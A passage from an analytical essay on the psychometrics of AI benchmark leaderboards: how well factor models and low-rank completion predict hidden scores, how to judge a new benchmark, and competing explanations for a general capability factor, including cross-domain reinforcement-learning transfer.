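| Information used | Typical error, in standard deviations | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| Release timing and scale | 0.74 | 46% |
| Mean index | 0.47 | 77% |
| First factor alone | 0.95 | 11% |
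| Three factors | 0.43 | 81% |
| Three factors and other facts about the model | 0.44 | 80% |

Each row uses whichever of four prediction methods had the lowest error. For the mean index and the three factors, this was *ridge regression*, a linear regression that shrinks its coefficients towards zero to limit the influence of chance patterns.

The mean index explains 31 percentage points more variance than release timing and scale do, so a model's other scores contain a lot of information that its age and size don't.

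The three factors reduce the average squared error by a further 0.037, with a 95 percent interval of 0.019 to 0.055. This gain is 3.7 percent of the variance in the standardised scores, or about a sixth of the error remaining after using the mean index. It met the criterion in Zhu's plan.

The gain was largest for τ³-Banking (0.056) and smallest for GDPval (0.026). Only the interval for τ²-Bench included zero. With one row per base model, the overall gain was almost the same, 0.038. It also didn't depend on using exactly three factors:

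| Number of factors | Gain over the mean index |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.021 |
| 3 | 0.037 |
| 4 | 0.058 |
| 5 | 0.059 |

All four intervals exclude zero.

#### Better weights or more dimensions

The gain may not come entirely from extra dimensions. Suppose a single ability produces all the correlations, the hidden benchmark loads 0.90 on it, and two other benchmarks load 0.95 and 0.60. The plain average of those two explains 62 percent of the variance in the hidden benchmark. A weighted sum that relies mostly on the benchmark with the higher loading explains 74 percent, even though there is only one ability.

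A regression on several factors can improve on the mean index by giving more weight to the more informative benchmarks. In the mean index, CritPt counts as much as GPQA Diamond, although most models score close to zero on CritPt. A fairer test would compare three factors with a one-factor model fitted to the same training groups.

#### The reversal with decision trees

The gain also depends on the prediction method. Random forests and gradient boosting combine many decision trees. Each tree sorts models by thresholds, such as whether a factor score is above 0.5, and makes one prediction for each group. With these methods, the three factors predicted all four work benchmarks worse than the mean index did. The average squared error roughly doubled for random forests, rising by 0.23, and rose by 0.18 for gradient boosting.

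Both tree methods were less accurate than ridge regression even when they used only the mean index, so giving the linear results more weight is reasonable. A tree needs many thresholds to approximate a straight line, and 77 configurations are few for learning them. Still, Zhu has shown a gain only for linear methods.

### Why the first factor predicts so poorly

The benchmarks in Zhu's data have an average correlation of 0.79, so a typical benchmark should explain about 62 percent of the variance in another. The first factor explains only 11 percent, less than release timing and scale do, so its score does not measure the general factor.

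The likely cause is how Zhu calculated the factor scores for this test. The three factors correlate because the general dimension runs through all of them. Ordinary factor scores keep this shared part, but the scores in the prediction test used weights that leave out the correlations between factors. The two sets of scores are related by

$$\hat{\mathbf f}_{\text{test}}=\Phi^{-1}\,\hat{\mathbf f}$$

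Here $\hat{\mathbf f}$ is the list of ordinary factor scores and $\Phi$ is the table of correlations between the factors. Multiplying by $\Phi^{-1}$ roughly subtracts from each factor score the part predictable from the others, then rescales the result. The first resulting score therefore mainly measures how a model's factor 1 score differs from what factors 2 and 3 would predict, and it leaves out most of the model's general level.

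For example, suppose two factors correlate at 0.7 and a hidden benchmark is the sum of both. The first factor explains 85 percent of the variance in that benchmark, but the part of it that can't be predicted from the second explains only 15 percent. Combined with the second factor, either version of the first predicts the benchmark perfectly. This is how Zhu's three factors can predict well together when the first predicts badly alone.

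This may also be why the tree methods did so badly. A linear regression can recover the general level as a weighted sum of the three scores, but a tree has to approximate that sum with separate thresholds on each score.

The 11 percent shows that an analyst shouldn't call the first factor in a software package's output "general" without checking what it predicts. It isn't evidence against a general dimension, which the mean index represents much better. It also doesn't undermine the R² of 0.505 between the first factor and release date, because Zhu calculated that from ordinary factor scores.

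### No separate factor for work

Three factors also improved the predictions for seven of the eight benchmarks outside the work group, and the average gain across those eight was 0.048, larger than the gain for the four work benchmarks. The extra information is therefore spread across the leaderboard and isn't specific to paid or agentic work. The predictive gain doesn't show that the work benchmarks form a separate factor, and they failed to form one under Zhu's planned rule.

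Closely related tests also stayed among the eleven predictors. Terminal-Bench Hard remained when Zhu hid Terminal-Bench 2.1, and τ²-Bench remained when Zhu hid τ³-Banking. Zhu didn't try hiding all four work benchmarks at once, which would be a stricter test of whether academic scores can predict work scores.

Even a very predictable benchmark can be worth running. The three factors explained 88 percent of the variance in GDPval scores, yet the non-reasoning version of Grok 4.3 scored 1.14 standard deviations above its prediction. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Llama 4 Maverick were among the models that scored well below theirs. A buyer who relied on the predictions would have underestimated Grok and overestimated the other two.

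### A larger table with two dimensions

*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) applied the same idea to a much larger table with many more gaps. The table covers 84 models and 133 benchmarks. Its 2,604 scores come from developers' reports and public leaderboards and fill 23.3 percent of the cells. The table has one setting per model and one column per benchmark family, because a near-copy of a row or column would make hidden scores too easy to predict.

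They describe the table as approximately *rank two*, which means that two numbers per model and two per benchmark reproduce the scores fairly well:

$$x_{mb}\approx u_{m1}v_{b1}+u_{m2}v_{b2}$$

Here $x_{mb}$ is the standardised score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$. The two $u$ values are the model's positions on two dimensions, and the two $v$ values are the benchmark's weights on those dimensions. The first product alone would describe a rank-one table.

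To choose the rank, Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested how well each one predicted hidden scores:

1. Hide some of each model's known scores.
2. Fill all the gaps with initial guesses.
3. Find the table of the chosen rank that comes closest to the filled-in table.
4. Replace the guesses with values from that table, but leave the known scores unchanged.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the values settle, then compare them with the hidden scores.

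Rank two gave the lowest error on both raw and logit scores. A stricter test predicted each of the newest 17 models from older models and two thirds of its own scores. Rank two was still best on logit scores, but ranks one to three were about equally good on raw scores. The evidence for a second dimension therefore depends partly on whether the scores are raw or logit.

The first component explains much more of the variance than the second. In four subsets of the table with no missing scores, one component explains 78 to 90 percent of the variance, and two explain 91 to 98 percent. These subsets are small, ranging from 42 models on four benchmarks to six models on thirteen, and the small number of models inflates the percentages.

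All 133 benchmarks have weights of the same sign on the first dimension. The second dimension has coding and long-document tests at one end, and competition maths and web search tests at the other. This contrast may partly reflect the age of the tests, since the maths end includes AIME 2026 and HMMT February 2026, while the coding end includes older tests such as MBPP+. Zeng and Papailiopoulos calculated both dimensions from the completed table, in which more than three quarters of the values are predictions from a rank-two model.

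Another check gives clearer support for a general dimension. Removing all the other benchmarks in the hidden benchmark's category, such as all the other maths tests, didn't make the predictions detectably worse, but removing those that correlated with it at 0.85 or more did. This suggests that a benchmark's best predictors often come from other subjects.

#### How accurate the predictions are

Zeng and Papailiopoulos built a practical predictor called BenchPress. It describes each model with three numbers, its average level and its positions on the two dimensions, and also gives each benchmark an average level. When they hid half of each model's scores, the median prediction error was 4.6 points.

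A median can hide large misses, however. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (Smola, 2026) used a simpler linear method to predict each model's other scores from five selected benchmarks, using an earlier version of the BenchPress data with 83 models and 49 benchmarks. If the estimated correlations had been exact, the predictions would have explained 75.6 percent of the variance. On models left out of the estimation, the actual R² was −0.085, slightly worse than guessing each benchmark's average.

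The problem was probably that too few models had scores on the same benchmarks. On a complete table of 5,452 models and 57 MMLU subjects, the expected R² was 0.921 and the actual R² was 0.920. Smola's result doesn't contradict BenchPress's median error, because BenchPress had more known scores per model. But his result does show that correlations from a sparse table can seem far more useful for prediction than they are.

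The number of dimensions also depends on the benchmarks. Smola needed two components to explain 90 percent of the variance in the MMLU table, but eight for a table of 114 varied benchmarks. These counts don't refute the rank-two result, because the number of components needed to explain a fixed percentage of variance can differ from the rank that predicts best. Zeng and Papailiopoulos claim rank two only for their data from May 2026 and say a third dimension could emerge.

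### Predicting stronger models

Developers and buyers most need predictions for new models, which are often stronger than those used to fit the method. Benchmark scores may relate to each other differently in these stronger models. For example, if every past model scored near zero on a hard test, their scores can't be used to predict how quickly results will rise once models start solving the tasks.

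Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, studied this problem within individual benchmarks. They compared 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, using a model's answers to at most 50 questions to estimate its score on the whole benchmark. When the old and new models covered the same range of ability, a regression on randomly chosen questions reduced the average error by 37 percent compared with averaging the answers.

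Zhang and colleagues fitted the methods to weaker models and tested them on the strongest ones. Most of the methods did no better than the simple average, and one kept a modest advantage. This is indirect evidence about leaderboards, because the methods made predictions from a benchmark's own questions, not from other benchmarks. But both kinds of prediction assume that new models resemble old ones.

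Zeng and Papailiopoulos found a related effect across benchmarks. They divided their models into thirds by release date and predicted scores for the newest third. Their predictions were more accurate when they fitted the method to the middle third than to the oldest.

They also predicted scores for 27 models using only earlier releases and a few of each model's own scores. The median error was 4.83 points with five known scores and 2.57 with ten. These figures understate the error because they include each known score as a prediction with zero error. If a model has 25 scores and ten of them are known, the median of all 25 errors is only the third smallest of the 15 actual prediction errors.

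Zhu's test doesn't address this problem, because it divides models into groups without regard to release date. A stricter version would fit the factors to models released before a cutoff and predict the scores of later ones.

### Judging a new benchmark

Zhu turns the analysis into a procedure for checking whether a new benchmark measures something the existing ones miss:

1. Adjust all the benchmarks, including the new one, for release date.
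2. Extract correlated factors from the residuals, and check whether the new benchmark belongs to a factor separate from the general one.
3. Hide the new benchmark, predict it from several factors and from the mean index, and check whether the factors do better by more than chance would explain.

There are four possible combinations of results:

| Separate factor | Several factors predict better | Likely meaning |
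|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The benchmark measures something beyond the general level that some other benchmarks also measure. |
| No | Yes | It shares smaller dimensions with other benchmarks but has no distinct factor. |
| No | No | It mostly repeats the general level, or it measures something that no other benchmark covers. |
| Yes | No | The factor may be unstable, or too small to improve predictions. |

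The four work benchmarks together match the second row, at least with linear methods. Zhu doesn't discuss the fourth combination, and describes a benchmark that fails both checks as "re-measuring the progress trend". That description is too narrow, because a test of an entirely new ability would also fail both. There would be no similar benchmarks to form a factor with it or help predict it.

The accuracy of the mean index helps to separate these cases. If the index explains 80 percent of the variance in the new benchmark, the benchmark is largely redundant. If it explains 5 percent, the benchmark measures either something new or mostly noise. To tell which, the developer can split the questions into two halves and compare the models' scores on them. A similar ranking on both halves would suggest a stable ability rather than noise.

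Smola similarly concludes that a benchmark adds information when existing benchmarks together predict its scores poorly, but that information is useful only if the scores are repeatable.

Zhu's prediction test used scores that still contained the release-date trend, which makes benchmarks easier to predict from each other. If the new benchmark is meant for choosing between current models, the test should be repeated on date-adjusted scores, or on models released within a few months of each other, to show how much the benchmark adds for that choice. The date trend should be estimated from the training groups alone, for the same reason the factors are.

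None of the four results can show that a benchmark measures what it is named for. Two tests can form a separate factor because they share software or a grading method. To find out whether GDPval measures professional work, researchers would need an outside criterion, such as the quality of models' work on real assignments, judged by people who don't know the benchmark scores. A benchmark could fail both checks and still predict that quality well if the work depends mainly on the general level.

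## What could produce a common factor

A model's average score predicts its other scores well, but several different causes could make it do so. They differ in what should remain after an analyst adjusts for release date and scale, and in what should happen when someone trains a model in only one domain:

| Explanation | After adjusting for date and scale | After training in one domain |
|---|---|---|
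| One underlying ability | All benchmarks still correlate, and one factor is enough | If the training raises the ability, every score rises |
| Separate abilities that developers improve together | Correlations remain only because some developers have more resources than others | Only scores in that domain rise |
| Overlapping elementary skills | All benchmarks still correlate, especially those with similar demands | Other scores rise in proportion to the overlap |
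| Shared training data and methods | Models with similar training have similar strengths and weaknesses | The effect depends on the starting model and the method |
| Direct optimisation for well-known benchmarks | Well-known benchmarks correlate more with each other than with new ones | Scores rise on the targeted benchmarks, but not on fresh tests of the same skill |

More than one of these can be true at once.

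### Two separate skills

Suppose that coding and maths are completely separate skills, and that four models come out each year. Average scores in both skills rise by 20 points a year. Each model is 5 points above or below its year's average in each skill, in every possible combination. The cells give coding and then maths:

| Year | Good at both | Better at coding | Better at maths | Weak at both |
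|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 35, 35 | 35, 25 | 25, 35 | 25, 25 |
| 2025 | 55, 55 | 55, 45 | 45, 55 | 45, 45 |
| 2026 | 75, 75 | 75, 65 | 65, 75 | 65, 65 |

Coding and maths scores correlate at 0.91 across all twelve models, and PC1 accounts for 96 percent of the variance. Adjusting for release date leaves every residual at +5 or −5 and the correlation at exactly 0. PC1's share falls to 50 percent, the minimum for two benchmarks, so no common factor remains.

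A common factor that remains after adjusting for release date doesn't prove there is a single ability. Suppose that eight models now come out each year, four from rich developers and four from poor ones. Having more money adds 10 points to the rich developers' scores in both maths and coding, and having less takes 10 points from the poor developers' scores in both. The residuals now correlate at 0.80, and PC1 accounts for 90 percent of their variance. But the two skills are as separate as before, so training a model only on maths would not improve its coding.

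Adjusting for training compute as well would remove only part of this effect. Developers also spend resources on researchers, licensed data and practice tasks, which neither compute nor parameter count measures. Differences in resources could therefore explain the correlations that remained in Krakauer's and Zhu's data after date adjustment. They could also explain the positive correlations among models released close together, which Krakauer calls "the strongest evidence against a purely statistical G".

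### Deep and contingent worlds

Greg Burnham, who wrote Epoch AI's component analysis, describes two worlds that would produce similar benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, one ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, and developers can only raise that ability. In the "contingent" world, models have many abilities that each take separate work to improve, and developers work on all of them because customers want them all.

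AI has resembled both worlds at different times. AlphaGo played the board game Go better than any human but could do nothing else. Early large language models looked more like the deep world, because training on ordinary web text let them beat specialised systems at many language tasks.

Burnham leans slightly towards the contingent world. One reason is the second component in his data, on which Claude models score highest. Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding, and its models did not become exceptional at advanced maths as a result. He sees stronger evidence in developers' heavy investment in specialised training data, including practice environments for particular industries. They would have less reason to invest in it if one ability governed everything. But he accepts that training in such environments might generalise well.

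The Claude component is evidence against only the strictest form of the deep world, in which developers can't specialise at all. A large general ability could exist alongside smaller specialised ones. The difference between the deep and contingent worlds matters for forecasts, because in the contingent world broad progress lasts only as long as developers can keep paying for improvements in each area.

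#### An unusual benchmark

Burnham proposes testing models on unusual tasks that were not in their training data and checking whether the scores correlate with general capability. They should correlate in the deep world, but in the contingent world there would be little reason for them to, because no developer would have worked on the skill being tested.

He sees two difficulties. Outsiders don't know what the training data contained, so they can't be sure which tests are unusual for a model. Benchmarks on which the best models do badly also attract more attention, which could make weak generalisation look more common than it is. Even a high correlation would leave some doubt, since an unusual test may still require familiar skills such as following instructions.

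Tests adapted from psychology come fairly close to this proposal, because developers have little commercial reason to train for them. *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 54 models with downloadable weights on text versions of 13 such tasks. The scores shared two dimensions, and the first was closely tied to scale. This makes it less likely that common dimensions arise only because developers respond to customer demand or work on famous benchmarks. But the link with scale could also appear if scale improved many separate abilities rather than a single one, and the models' training data may have included published descriptions of the original tasks.

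A weak correlation can also mislead. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, scores on the picture version of the pattern puzzles hardly correlated with standard benchmarks, but the models may have had trouble reading the images rather than reasoning. In another of the paper's tests, a search for hidden tokens, GPT-5 scored 0.63 from pictures alone and 0.99 when it also had the same information as text. An unusual benchmark should therefore come in more than one format.

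### Overlapping elementary skills

The psychologist Godfrey Thomson proposed in 1916 that a general factor could arise without a general ability. In his *sampling theory*, each test draws on many elementary skills, and tests correlate because they share some of those skills.

Suppose there are $N$ unrelated elementary skills, all equally variable, and that a test score is the sum of the skills the test uses. If test $x$ uses a random share $p_x$ of them and test $y$ a share $p_y$, the tests have about $Np_xp_y$ skills in common. Their expected correlation is

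$$r_{xy}\approx\frac{Np_xp_y}{\sqrt{Np_x}\,\sqrt{Np_y}}=\sqrt{p_x}\,\sqrt{p_y}$$

If there are 100 elementary skills and two tests each use 80 of them, chosen at random, the tests share about 64. Their scores then correlate at 64/80, or 0.80, close to the average correlation in Zhu's data.

The formula has the same form as the one-factor model, in which the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings, here $\sqrt{p_x}$ and $\sqrt{p_y}$. A perfect fit to one factor could therefore come from a single ability or from a hundred unrelated skills, and no factor analysis of the correlations could distinguish the two cases.

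Real tests don't sample skills at random, so tests with similar demands should correlate more strongly than a single factor predicts. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) found this pattern alongside a general factor. BIG-Bench Hard and MuSR were still positively correlated after allowing for the factor, perhaps because both need multi-step reasoning. So were GPQA and MMLU-Pro, which both require specialist knowledge. But a general ability with narrower abilities beneath it would also produce these correlations.

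Benchmark names are a poor guide to how much the tests overlap. The ADeLe Team, which rates how much each question demands of 18 capabilities, examined 14 benchmarks. For nine of them, it found no match between the capabilities the benchmark was meant to measure and those it measured.

*Mutualism*, another theory from human psychology, explains a common factor without a single underlying ability. It proposes that separate abilities help each other grow, as when better reading helps a child learn history. In language models, practice in coding might improve maths, and vice versa. Unlike sampling theory, mutualism requires that learning in one area helps learning in another, which researchers can test by training models.

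### Statistical and mechanistic factors

Krakauer contrasts a *mechanistic* factor, which comes from a shared way of processing information, with a *statistical* one, which comes from shared training text or from the general improvement of models over time. His examples of a shared mechanism are the transformer architecture and training to predict text.

The distinction is not clear-cut, because factor analysis describes differences between models. As the ADeLe Team points out, a capability that nearly all models of a generation have, or nearly all lack, can't appear as a factor. An architecture that all the models share can't by itself explain why one scores higher than another, but it could explain why a difference in something else, such as compute, affects many scores.

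To decide between the two kinds of factor, Krakauer removed PC1 separately from the scores of two successive periods and checked whether the same benchmarks still grouped together. With four benchmarks, the correlations for four of the six pairs kept the same sign. With five, the correlation between GSM8K and GPQA Diamond stayed negative and stable (−0.74, then −0.77), but the one between MATH and GPQA Diamond fell from 0.92 to 0.13. He calls the verdict mixed. He thinks the broad division between reasoning and execution is mechanistic, while the finer groupings depend on which models are in the sample.

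Each period has only seven or eight models, too few to support even a mixed conclusion. Random signs would match for three of the six pairs on average, so four matches could easily occur by chance. For a pair chosen in advance, a fall in correlation from 0.92 to 0.13 between two groups of seven would occur by chance roughly one time in twenty. Krakauer compared ten pairs, which makes at least one such fall more likely.

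Removing PC1 also makes the residuals negatively correlated. PC1 weights Krakauer's benchmarks almost equally, so each model's residuals add up to about zero, and a model above zero on one benchmark must be below zero on others. With $p$ benchmarks, the average correlation between residuals must be about $-1/(p-1)$, or −0.25 for five. Krakauer found −0.24 across all 19 models. He takes the negative correlations as evidence that models gain some abilities at the expense of others, but most of them would appear even without such trade-offs.

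Even if the same benchmarks grouped together in every period, that wouldn't establish what causes the general factor. Reasoning tests could group together because they make similar demands, while differences in developers' resources could cause reasoning scores to correlate with scores on other tests.

### Achievement or intelligence

Ilić and Gignac ask whether the general factor reflects intelligence or *achievement*, meaning knowledge and skill acquired through training. They use a definition of intelligence that requires solving novel problems. But language models learn from so much text that a benchmark question may resemble many they have already seen.

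Their example is Watson, the IBM computer that beat two Jeopardy! champions in 2011. The psychologist Douglas Detterman argued that this didn't show intelligence, because IBM had built Watson for that quiz. He proposed testing computers on a new set of IQ tests written by experts. At the first level of his challenge, programmers could supply data and algorithms after the tests were written. At the second, the computer would have to organise the information itself with the algorithms it already had.

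Ilić and Gignac suggest that modern models may partly meet the second standard, since developers know they shouldn't train on the benchmarks. But models often fail to generalise what they have learned and make mistakes most people would avoid. The study's tests can't resolve this, because two of the three meant to measure reasoning on new problems were maths tests, and none used the pattern puzzles psychologists favour.

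Krakauer reports that Ilić and Gignac decided in favour of achievement, but in the published paper they leave the question open by calling the factor "artificial general ability". Achievement can also be general, as with a student who has studied hard in every subject, so the achievement reading doesn't require a separate cause for each benchmark. It does predict that the general factor will matter less on truly unfamiliar tasks.

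### Training in one domain and testing in others

An experiment can show what would happen if a developer improved only one skill, which correlations between finished models can't. Most of the recent experiments use *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earns rewards, such as answering correctly.

Maths scores often improve after training in other domains. *When Domains Interact* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model, separately on data from four domains. Its score on MATH500, a set of competition problems, rose by about 20 points whichever domain it trained on. Science scores also improved with training in other domains, though less readily, while logic and puzzle scores improved mainly with training in their own domains.

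*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) found much the same in six domains. Maths, coding and science benefited from training on other domains, but logic, simulation and table-reading gained little. The paper argues that this is because models' original training text already contained a lot of maths, code and science, and reinforcement learning draws out that knowledge. This would also explain why very different training gave similar gains on MATH500. Transfer was much weaker on harder maths and coding tests, where drawing out existing knowledge may not be enough.

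The limits of this transfer are clearer further from maths and code. *Breaking Barriers* (2025) compared 18 models before and after reinforcement learning, then ran its own training experiments. Gains carried over between maths and coding but not to less structured domains, such as law and medicine. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) found that maths training barely improved performance even in coding and science, and made larger models worse at logic puzzles.

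How training on one skill affects others also depends on the starting model and the training method. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), training on the same maths data moved a Qwen model's and a Gemma model's scores in opposite directions on many other tasks. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) compared reinforcement learning on maths with fine-tuning on example answers. Reinforcement learning preserved other skills better, but neither method produced large gains outside maths.

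Results for agents are also mixed. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) trained agents in one environment and tested them in others. The agents usually improved in the new environments, but they did much better in the one they had trained in, and training sometimes made them worse. According to *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026), skills transfer better from environments that provide richer information and require more complex planning. *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* (2026) reports broader generalisation from training on general tasks inside a computer environment, without specialised agent data.

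*Distillation*, in which a student model learns from a teacher model, can pass on skills outside the training topic. In *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026), students that were guided by a teacher on coding or science questions generally improved at maths too. Whether the teacher and student had the same origin mattered more than the questions' topic. Models that learn from related teachers could therefore acquire similar strengths across many benchmarks, as the shared-methods explanation predicts.

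These experiments are evidence against the strict deep world, because training can raise one score while leaving others unchanged or lowering them, and against completely separate abilities, because coding practice can improve maths. Partly overlapping abilities fit both results better, and some of the variation is due to the starting model and method.

However, the experiments mostly concern the last stage of training, often in small models. They don't test whether the much larger initial training on text builds one broad ability or many separate skills. Training copies of one model, each in a different domain, and measuring their gains in all the other domains would connect transfer more closely to the general factor. If overlapping skills cause the factor, the pairs of domains with the most transfer should also have the most strongly correlated scores among models of similar age, scale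 and resources.
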